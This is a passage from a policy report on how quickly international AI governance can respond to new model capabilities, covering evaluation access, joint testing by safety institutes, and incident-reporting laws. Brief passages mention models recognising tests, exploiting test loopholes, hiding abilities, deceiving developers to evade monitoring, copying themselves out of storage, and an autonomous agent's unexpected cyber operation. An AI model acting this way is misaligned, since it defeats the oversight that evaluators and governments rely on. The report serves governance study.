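Finally, separate bodies sometimes come to coordinate on their own. The World Trade Organization grew out of a general tariff agreement and numerous smaller treaties, but that took decades. Cihon and colleagues left open whether loosely coordinated AI initiatives could respond to policy developments in time, and recommended monitoring whether the initiatives conflict, cooperate deliberately or fill gaps. The record since then is mixed. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI combined their overlapping memberships in 2024, which is the kind of consolidation that defenders of networks predict. But Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg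 found a weak division of labour, which suggests that much coordination remains to be done.

Cihon and colleagues take neither side. They think a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They reached the same conclusion in *Fragmentation and the Future*, a journal version that also considers machines able to outperform people at every task.

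### An atomic energy agency for AI

The best-known proposal for a central body would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for nuclear programmes, monitors compliance and controls access to materials. According to Kerry and colleagues, its most prominent advocates are UN secretary-general António Guterres and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

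Such a body might respond faster than a network. If one organisation employed the testers, could inspect the laboratories and could order restrictions, it would hardly need to tell anyone else before acting. It would also make one decision instead of leaving each national government to decide in turn. Cihon and colleagues add that a central organisation with a forecasting unit could use its findings to shape policy everywhere, perhaps before a problem arose. In the invented example above, where telling a foreign government took one week and deciding took six, a central body might save most of those seven weeks. The eight weeks needed to bring a restriction into force could remain, especially if national authorities had to enforce it.

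Access to companies may be the strongest reason to want a central body. *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions, such as what to build, which safeguards to use, and when to release it. Governments that depend on voluntary disclosure find out when a company chooses to tell them. An inspector with a right of entry wouldn't have to wait, although a national inspector could have that right too.

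Roberts and colleagues reject the idea of an IAEA for AI. They repeat the worry about brittleness. They also think the body would need unprecedented powers over private companies, which would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture it. The IAEA itself also developed slowly. Governments founded it in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. They were helped by a consensus on the danger of nuclear weapons, and no such consensus exists for AI.

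Their objection that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology is less convincing. They themselves say that the ability to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated that agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to deal with the main risks. *Architecture Without an Architect?* likewise describes computing power, cloud services and model development as chokepoints that a small number of firms control. Those chokepoints matter most before release, because an inspectorate has much less to inspect after a developer publishes a model's weights. An agency of this kind would therefore have to learn of capabilities early, when there is the least evidence of them.

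The more immediate problem for a central body is political. *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that major change in the institutions of world order requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When UN members discussed AI at their Summit of the Future in 2024, they had little interest in creating an ambitious new institution and even less money for one. According to the review, worries about cybersecurity after the release of Claude Mythos Preview were starting to change attitudes by mid-2026. But a central body created only after a disaster can't help respond to that disaster.

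### Strengthening the network instead

Roberts and colleagues would rather improve the existing arrangement, which they describe as a "weak" regime complex because its institutions have some links but mostly work separately. This separation does little harm when the institutions cover very different subjects, such as rules for autonomous weapons and standards for business risk management, but it does more harm when several bodies write competing versions of the same rules or standards.

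A stronger version would have shared targets, better information exchange, formal partnerships between institutions and procedures for settling conflicts. Their highest priority is an expert body whose findings others would accept, so that separate institutions could work towards common goals. They suggest the OECD as a stopgap, ideally at the request of the G20, which is more representative and has previously given the OECD work on international tax. Creating new institutions comes second, because each one risks dividing authority further.

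The argument most relevant to speed is that one forum can make progress while another is stuck. Its main precedent is climate policy. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful agreement, governments put less effort into a central bargain and more into encouraging action by cities, companies and individual states.

Climate policy is an odd model for a quick response. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that it took decades of failure to get where it is, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites climate change as a warning, because governments have found it hard to act despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. Roberts and colleagues judge their options by political legitimacy, which includes whether states will accept an arrangement and coordinate under it. That is a sensible test of whether the arrangement can be built, but they don't test whether it would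 be fast enough. Their proposals would probably help governments notice a problem and tell others about it sooner. They would do less to speed up decisions, because every government would still decide for itself and could break its promises. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice.

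### What the timing of peace operations can show

Research on other subjects has measured and compared how quickly international organisations make decisions. Each of these organisations has some kind of central decision-making body, so the research cannot settle whether a network would be faster. It can help explain why some groups of governments decide faster than others, which matters for both networks and central bodies.

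For her book *Time to React*, Heidi Hardt collected data on 61 peace operations that four regional organisations launched between 1991 and 2009, and interviewed 50 of the organisations' ambassadors. According to Michael Snyder's review in The Global Observatory, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times*, she measured the time from a request by the host government or the UN to the start of the operation on the ground. The African Union was the fastest, averaging 3.8 months. The EU was the slowest, at 6 months, although it had the most money and military capacity. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States fell in between.

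Hardt attributes the difference to informal ties. African Union ambassadors had more chances to settle disagreements off the record, in corridors or over dinner, while the EU's committee held one formal meeting after another. Organisations where most ambassadors considered each other friends tended to decide faster. In 2008, for example, Serbia threatened to end the OSCE's mission in Kosovo. Serbia's ambassador, who had become friends with colleagues at a regular lunch for the OSCE's female ambassadors, argued against her own government's position, and Serbia dropped the threat.

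Snyder found the book persuasive but its methods less convincing. Hardt did not control for the make-up of the operations, and ambassadors are likely to hesitate longer over a large military force than over a handful of civilian advisers. If the EU was launching more demanding missions, that might explain some or all of the gap. He also objects that her explanation covers only the decision and leaves out the difficult work of finding troops and equipment, and that she mostly assumes faster is better, even though a battalion that arrives quickly may not have enough rifles.

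Later experience in Africa supports the point about troops. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reports that neither the African Union nor the West African bloc ECOWAS has kept its long-standing promise to deploy a specialised standby unit against violent extremists. Regional blocs seem to have full control of their standby forces, so the African Union cannot send them on joint missions. Other organisations have had similar trouble. Maastricht University's announcement of Yf Reykers's book *Multinational Rapid Response Mechanisms* (Routledge), which compares such forces, calls their track record disappointing. An AI network could likewise agree quickly but fail to act because it relied on national regulators to enforce the decision.

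Hardt's averages are measured from the request for help, so they leave out the time an AI institute would first need to establish that there is a problem. GLM-5.3 followed Claude Mythos Preview by about four months. If all of that time had been available for the response, an organisation as quick as the African Union would just about have met the deadline, and one as slow as the EU would have missed it.

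The finding about informal ties probably carries over, because officials who already know and trust each other can presumably share an awkward test result more readily whatever the subject. Strengthening these ties also takes few resources and requires no treaty. However, they speed up communication only between the people who have them. China isn't a member of the International Network, so better personal relations within that group wouldn't help a warning reach Beijing.

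### Severity, vetoes and delegated powers

*When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* (2023) examines what makes organisations respond at all by comparing the policy decisions of eight organisations with broad remits against the course of armed conflicts between 1980 and 2015. The researchers tested whether responses depended on how severe the problem was, how much member states depended on each other, and how unequal in power they were. The organisations did respond to conflict, and severity was the main factor. A closer look at the UN Security Council found the same.

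This suggests that organisations generally pay attention to the problems they exist to solve, which is reassuring, but less so for AI. Deaths and refugees show how severe a war is, whereas a new AI capability may have harmed nobody by the time governments most need to act. If AI bodies behave like these organisations, they will respond well to serious incidents but poorly to alarming test results.

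Disagreement among members also causes delay, even in the UN Security Council, which is among the most centralised international bodies and has the power to bind every UN member. *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) examines how quickly civil wars reach the Council's agenda. According to a summary by PoliSciData, access to the agenda was slower or more complicated when members' preferences differed more, and this was true of the ten elected members as well as the five permanent ones.

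Voting rules can reduce that wait. Researchers compared the output of 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011, covering tens of thousands of decisions. Because the EU makes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission only about a dozen, they measured each organisation against its own past. They then looked at how far each one used majority votes instead of requiring unanimity, how much authority it delegated to independent officials or courts, and how much access it gave to outsiders such as companies, scientists and campaigners.

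Organisations that relied more on majority voting increased their output more in the long run. For example, the EU extended majority voting with the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, and its output rose by about 120 decisions between 2010 and 2011, close to what the statistical model predicted. Access for outsiders had no clear effect by itself but was associated with higher output where majority voting was common. This combination is relevant to AI because companies hold much of the information, and a single government's veto can waste what outsiders contribute.

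Organisations that delegated more authority to independent bodies tended to produce fewer decisions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. By the model's estimate, a substantial increase in delegation would have cut the Whaling Commission's output in 1991 from six resolutions to four. This may be because governments spend time supervising officials they don't fully trust. The drop was smaller, and sometimes became a gain, in organisations that were very open to outsiders.

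These results need some caution because a count of decisions doesn't measure how quickly an organisation made each one or whether it did any good. The effect of majority voting also loses statistical significance in some versions of the analysis. The count covers only decisions by the main body where governments meet, so it would miss any restrictions that a central AI agency ordered by itself, however quickly the agency acted.

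Other research is more favourable to independent officials. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall argues that organisations perform poorly mainly because states tend to use them for narrow national interests, and that organisations perform better when they have more freedom to make policy independently of states. The two findings aren't necessarily in conflict. An organisation can achieve more of its goals while its member governments pass fewer resolutions, and formal powers don't guarantee independence in practice.

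How quickly an AI body responds seems to depend more on how many governments can veto its decisions than on whether it is called a network or an agency. A central authority in which every member has a veto could easily be slower than a loose group whose members can act without the rest. Majority voting would speed up joint decisions, but governments are least likely to accept it on national security, and several already treat advanced AI as a national security issue.

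## Noticing a new capability and agreeing on what it means

A government can learn about a new model's capabilities from the company that built it, from tests its own institute runs before or after release, or from independent evaluators. The times below are rough and based on a serious evaluation taking at least one to two weeks, as METR's does.

| Source | When a government can know | Who controls access |
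|---|---|---|
| The company | Whenever the company chooses to tell it | The company |
| An institute's tests before release | At least one to two weeks after the company hands over the model | Usually the company |
| An institute's tests after release | At least one to two weeks after release | The company for a closed model, nobody for an open-weight one |
| Independent evaluators | When they finish and share their results | The company before release, and afterwards as for institutes |

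Companies usually learn of a new capability first because they test their own models during development. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it on 26 June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This kind of disclosure is quick, but a government can't check what the company tells it without testing the model.

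Testing a model before release lets a government check it for problems, which are sometimes fixed before the public has access. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that Britain's AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons. Developers fixed all of them before release, without any regulator having to make a decision.

However, pre-release tests that find no dangerous abilities are weaker evidence of safety than they used to be. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

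That is a good reason to test again afterwards. An institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro within about a month of the weights' release. But if a model is closed and an institute has only ordinary customer access, the model's safeguards may prevent the institute from detecting an ability the model has.

Independent evaluators add expertise that institutes may lack. METR studies whether models could copy themselves and operate alone, and Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming. They depend on companies for access to models before release, and nobody has settled how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026)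 reports that key companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, and asks how to make sure the results are useful.

Institutes can save time by not testing everything in depth. France's institute recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running light tests to see whether to investigate further. This seems sensible for an institute with a small staff and several new models to assess, though a light test could miss an ability that takes skill to draw out.

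### Agreements on early access

Most access to models before release depends on voluntary agreements. AISI has such agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

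CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Companies often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

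The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office request documents, require access to a general-purpose model and bring in independent experts to evaluate it, so the Office doesn't have to rely on goodwill. But RUSI says that companies are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. AISI isn't a regulator, which may help explain why companies show it unreleased models. If so, an institute that is given the power to enforce rules could learn about new capabilities later, unless it also has a legal right to early access and uses it.

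In June 2026 President Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners, aiming to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

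If testing takes two weeks, a 30-day preview leaves the government 16 days to tell others, choose a measure and bring it into effect. It may have longer before the public gets the model, because the 30 days end when trusted partners receive it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a preview of only three days.

The order also covers only models whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold, so it would exclude one that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The framework doesn't cover open models either, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). For Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, American officials will probably have to rely on intelligence or on tests after release.

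The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres check the evaluations, but acknowledges that this would take longer. Some of that delay might be worthwhile, since a mistaken finding could hold up a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

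The order says it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, which is highly critical of the administration, argues that companies can hardly refuse to take part. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

### The International Network

Governments set up the International Network in November 2024 to connect their institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created institutes, but none of them appeared on UK AISI's July 2026 list of members.

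The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took its present name, which drops the word "safety", and refocused on the science of evaluation. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of both name and mandate. Britain became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. CAISI, which hosted the meeting, sees the Network partly as a place to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026).

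The Network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third in July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, on AI agents, was the largest. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the test's two parts, on everyday risks and hacking.

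Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models, one open-weight and one closed, about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Korean. France and South Korea also varied the models' settings and the grading instructions, while Australia and France added their own measures. The safer model passed at most about 57% of its tasks in any language, and the other at most about 35%. An earlier exercise that tested conversation found pass rates of up to 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the lower pass rates are only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

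The same part of the exercise examined whether AI models could mark the results. The two models tested disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the humans for most languages. These results suggest that institutes using automatic marking to test new models quickly still need people to check it, including speakers of each language.

For hacking, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on the same public sets of tasks. They began with identical settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings to see how much they mattered:

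- Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's.
- Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, though UK AISI cautions that too low a limit could hide what a stronger model can do.
- Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the tests may have underestimated them.

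Two competent institutes could test the same model and reach different conclusions about how dangerous it is. Joint tests help them find out why before an emergency, when they would have little time to compare methods.

UK AISI doesn't say how long the third exercise took, but its results appeared about five months after the second exercise. A joint test at that pace might finish only after open-weight models had caught up with a new hacking ability. But the participants wanted to improve their methods, not respond to a new model, and they kept the models' names out of the published account.

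The United States is not named as a participant in the second or third exercise. Most of the leading developers are American, so the other institutes practised without the member most likely to see a new capability first.

In July 2026, 20 months after founding the Network, the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice. The guidance covers how independent evaluators should choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep records. It seems to be the Network's latest major product as of December 2026. When UK AISI announced the guidance, it didn't mention a fourth joint test, but said that members would work on further guidance, particularly for agents.

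The Network's mandate is to improve measurement. It has no authority over its members or over companies, so it cannot demand access to a model, make a member share a result or order a developer to delay a release. An institute that finds something alarming still has to decide whom to tell, and the others have to decide whether to believe it.

### Shared scientific assessments

Governments that don't exchange test results may still be able to agree on the science. The International AI Safety Report and a newer United Nations panel are both meant to give them a common account of what AI can do and how risky it is.

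World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, which is the reverse of the Network's membership. The report doesn't recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to accept.

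Wide participation takes time. Specialists review early drafts, and then the advisory panel, senior scientists, companies and campaign groups review a combined draft. Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025, and the report came out in February 2026, about a year after the first. A year is a long wait at the rate of progress METR measured.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were adding shorter "Key Updates" to the International AI Safety Report because a single annual report could not keep up. The first appeared on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first covered capabilities, and the second covered risk management and technical safeguards.

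The updates cut the wait considerably, but even six weeks is too long for a first warning. The February 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. If the next full edition also appears in February, it will come ten months after that announcement and six months after the open-weight GLM-5.3.

The UN General Assembly established its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 (Onmanorama, 2026). Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, according to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ahead of a fuller one. One of its central findings was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

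The panel presented its findings on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. It must report to each later Dialogue, and the next is on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). In the meantime, the panel has begun publishing briefs on particular subjects, which may help in the same way as the Key Updates.

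Neither body can spot a dangerous model within weeks, which is an institute's job. Their assessments are more useful as preparation. For example, if governments have already accepted that models can hide abilities during tests, an institute that suspects this of a new model won't first have to explain that it is possible. But agreeing on the science doesn't settle how to govern AI. After the Geneva meeting, its chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

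### Signs that this step is failing

One institute may have access to a model while the others do not. CEPA reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview. It published an evaluation within a week, but other governments had no institute of their own that could check it. This failure can be recognized when officials in several countries cite the same test and no second institute has repeated it. The test may be sound, but a mistake in it would mislead all of them.

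Access can also disappear. The American export controls of June 2026 barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, according to RUSI. Read literally, the ban would include the staff of allied institutes.

Test results may also be impossible to compare, which is likely if two institutes publish different scores for the same model and readers can't tell whether the model's version, the settings or a fault in the test explains the difference. A common cause could be that one institute tested a version without safeguards and the other tested the public product. Officials can ask each institute which version it tested, how many attempts it allowed, what token limit it set and how it marked the answers. If the institutes can't answer, officials shouldn't base decisions on the scores.

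Agreement can be misleading too. Two institutes that use the same public tasks and the same faulty software may get the same wrong result, so a second test is more informative if it uses some different tasks.

Finally, a finding may be too sensitive to share. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about methods, but would withhold details such as test questions on weapons and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers, and models could learn the test answers during training. Thurnherr (2025), a researcher at King's College London, proposes that the British and American institutes sort information into what they share with the Network, what they withhold and what they decide case by case. Sorting in advance would save time, although the most alarming results seem likely to need case-by-case decisions.

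The American framework makes secrecy a bigger problem. Its test of hacking ability is classified, and the administration has not published the framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. CAISI, not the NSA, is the American member of the Network, so the NSA, an intelligence agency, would have to pass a finding to CAISI before it could reach the other institutes that way.

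A government that restricts or delays a model without showing its allies the evidence is probably either keeping a finding secret or acting without good evidence, and other governments can't easily tell which. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The public could see the delay but had no test result to explain it.

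Secure channels between governments can help. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership their institutes began in 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They will also regularly exchange information on capabilities, risks and test methods, and work on compatible security standards. They have agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations but have not yet committed to either, and the announcement sets no deadline for passing on a finding.

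Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. Britain could share a secret finding with Canada through Five Eyes channels, but it would need another way to tell the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore or Kenya.

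## Alerting other governments and companies

Once a company or institute has confirmed a danger, the news has to reach people who can act on it. The EU and California now require companies to report serious AI incidents, but the authorities that receive these reports have no duty to warn foreign governments. Beyond what these laws require, companies and international bodies choose what to share.

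| Channel | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does the report cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Company to a national authority, which tells the European Commission | 2, 10 or 15 days | Within the EU |
| EU code of practice, largest models | Company to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Foreign companies report to the EU, which need not tell other governments |
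| California's SB 53 | Company to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty to pass it on |
| OECD reporting format | Anyone who chooses to use it | None | Only if someone sends it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies to each other | None in law | Between companies |

### Incident reports required by law

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that provide these systems must report a serious incident to the authority in the member state where it happened. They normally have 15 days from becoming aware of it, but 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately whether or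 not it acts. If the company and the authority both used all their time, the authority would act 22 days after the company became aware of the incident, or 9 days after for critical infrastructure.

It is unclear when this duty begins. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and incident reporting may or may not have been included. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for many of these systems and August 2028 for those in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under the amendment, some reports also go directly to the AI Office, mainly when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. In those cases, the Office no longer has to wait for a national authority to pass the report on.

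Companies may hesitate to report incidents if they expect a penalty. In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm is waiting to see whether this holds in practice.

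For the largest general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets four deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

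The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report must also include anything the company recommends that the authorities do. This could save time at the next stage by giving officials at least one option from the people who know the model best. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

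California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. CalMatters (2025) reports that fines can reach $1 million per violation.

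Hardly any of this information goes beyond the state government. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A foreign regulator might therefore not learn about a January 2026 incident until a year later, and the summary would not name the developer. The office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, which would at least send the reports to a government that conducts foreign policy.

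### Harm first, warning later

These deadlines are short compared with the roughly four months that open-weight models took to follow Claude Mythos Preview. But most of the duties apply only after something has gone wrong. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 was not an incident under either law, despite the model's hacking ability, so nobody had to report anything until somebody used the model to do damage.

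The EU code defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company has to report them only as background to a serious incident that did happen, and it can leave them out of its first report. California comes closer to an early warning by requiring large developers to send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of their models, normally every three months. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this duty is legally binding, so employees who report a breach have legal protection. The AI Office has its own confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Whistleblowers can raise an alarm before any reporting deadline starts, but officials then have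 to work out whether they are right.

The laws also define incidents differently. California's definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, while the EU code requires a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. But California explicitly includes cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even without injury.

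In late July 2026, journalists reported the first case of an autonomous AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. If such an agent broke into another company's servers and copied some files, the EU code would probably treat this as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer. If the agent got in through a flaw in a commercial product, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could also apply. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to give warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. But that warning would come from the product's manufacturer and might not mention AI. The three authorities could each receive only part of the information, or none, and have no common term for the incident.

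Unlike the AI rules, the Cyber Resilience Act lets a manufacturer warn national and EU authorities at the same time. The manufacturer files its warning on a single platform, and both the responsible national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency receive it, according to a comparison by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A fuller notice follows within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, so the first warning doesn't have to wait for a full explanation.

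### A common format and company warnings

The OECD has tried to make reports of AI incidents compatible. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 pieces of information that a report can contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts the format. They include what happened, when, how severe the harm was and who suffered it. The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news coverage. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU wants its reporting rules to fit with international efforts such as the monitor.

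If the EU and California both used the OECD's reporting format, officials could compare their reports and notice when two incidents had the same cause. But the OECD can't make anyone file a report or make a government forward one. A monitor that relies on news coverage can't detect an incident before the press reports it, and many near misses never make the news.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other much earlier, since their agreement covers dangerous capabilities and flaws in safeguards as well as attacks. Their warnings also cross borders more easily than a government report, because a company can share a warning with its own staff anywhere. But all six members are American. A warning about a new way to bypass safeguards would not reach Moonshot AI or Z.ai through the Forum, even if their models had the same flaw. The agreement is between companies, so a government hears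 about the problem only if a member company tells it separately.

Governments have shown some interest in closing these gaps. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists incident sharing among the AI topics leaders discussed at the 2026 G7 summit in Evian, France.

### How governments report disease and radiation

Two older systems require governments to warn each other about dangers that cross borders. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event qualifies. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, always qualify. Any other event qualifies if officials judge that it meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, and it could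 lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

This test may be the part of the health rules most useful for AI, because it doesn't depend on a complete list of categories. Officials can report a disease that nobody has named yet. GLM-5.3 would have met the threshold of a similar test on the day of its release, with one yes for its serious abilities and another because anyone in the world could download it. Officials would sometimes disagree on the answers, and governments might receive many reports that came to nothing, but a notification is far less burdensome than a restriction.

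Each country must also have a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. The WHO can pick up rumours from the press or from doctors and ask the government concerned to confirm them, and that government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If a government won't cooperate and the risk is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries. AI governance has nothing comparable. A body with these powers could ask the United States about a rumoured capability but couldn't give it orders, so governments would have a binding duty to reply without being under a central authority.

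The health rules work less well for grading severity. The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency and, since an amendment took effect in September 2025, a more serious "pandemic emergency", but there is still no milder grade. Prompt notification also doesn't guarantee a prompt decision. In 2014, months passed between the first notice of Ebola and the declaration of an emergency.

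The nuclear rules followed a failure to give warning. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if an accident could send a significant amount of radioactive material across its borders, but it sets no deadline in hours.

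A separate scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, rates severity from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. It is mainly used to explain events to the public. Countries use it voluntarily, and the IAEA asks them to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 5 after a week and raised it to level 7 after about a month. A country that waited for the final rating before taking precautions would have acted far too late.

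An AI scale would have the same difficulty, and the lack of a common unit of measurement would be a worse one. Nuclear experts can at least measure how much radioactive material has escaped, but no unit covers a stolen model, a bypassed safeguard and an agent that hid its actions. The harm from any of these may also depend on what somebody does months later, so a scale based on damage would put all three near zero on the first day. A more practical system would classify early reports by what the recipient needs to do, for example "for information", "check your systems" or "act today", and grade severity later.

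Sweden could make its discovery because radiation drifts across borders, which lets neighbours catch a government that stays silent. Other governments can also detect a dangerous ability in an open-weight model by downloading and testing it. But if the model is closed or unreleased, they have nothing to test, and the company knows more than its own government does. A duty to alert others that fell only on governments, as the nuclear and health duties do, would therefore miss much of the important information unless each government first required its companies to report.

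### The Paris Declaration

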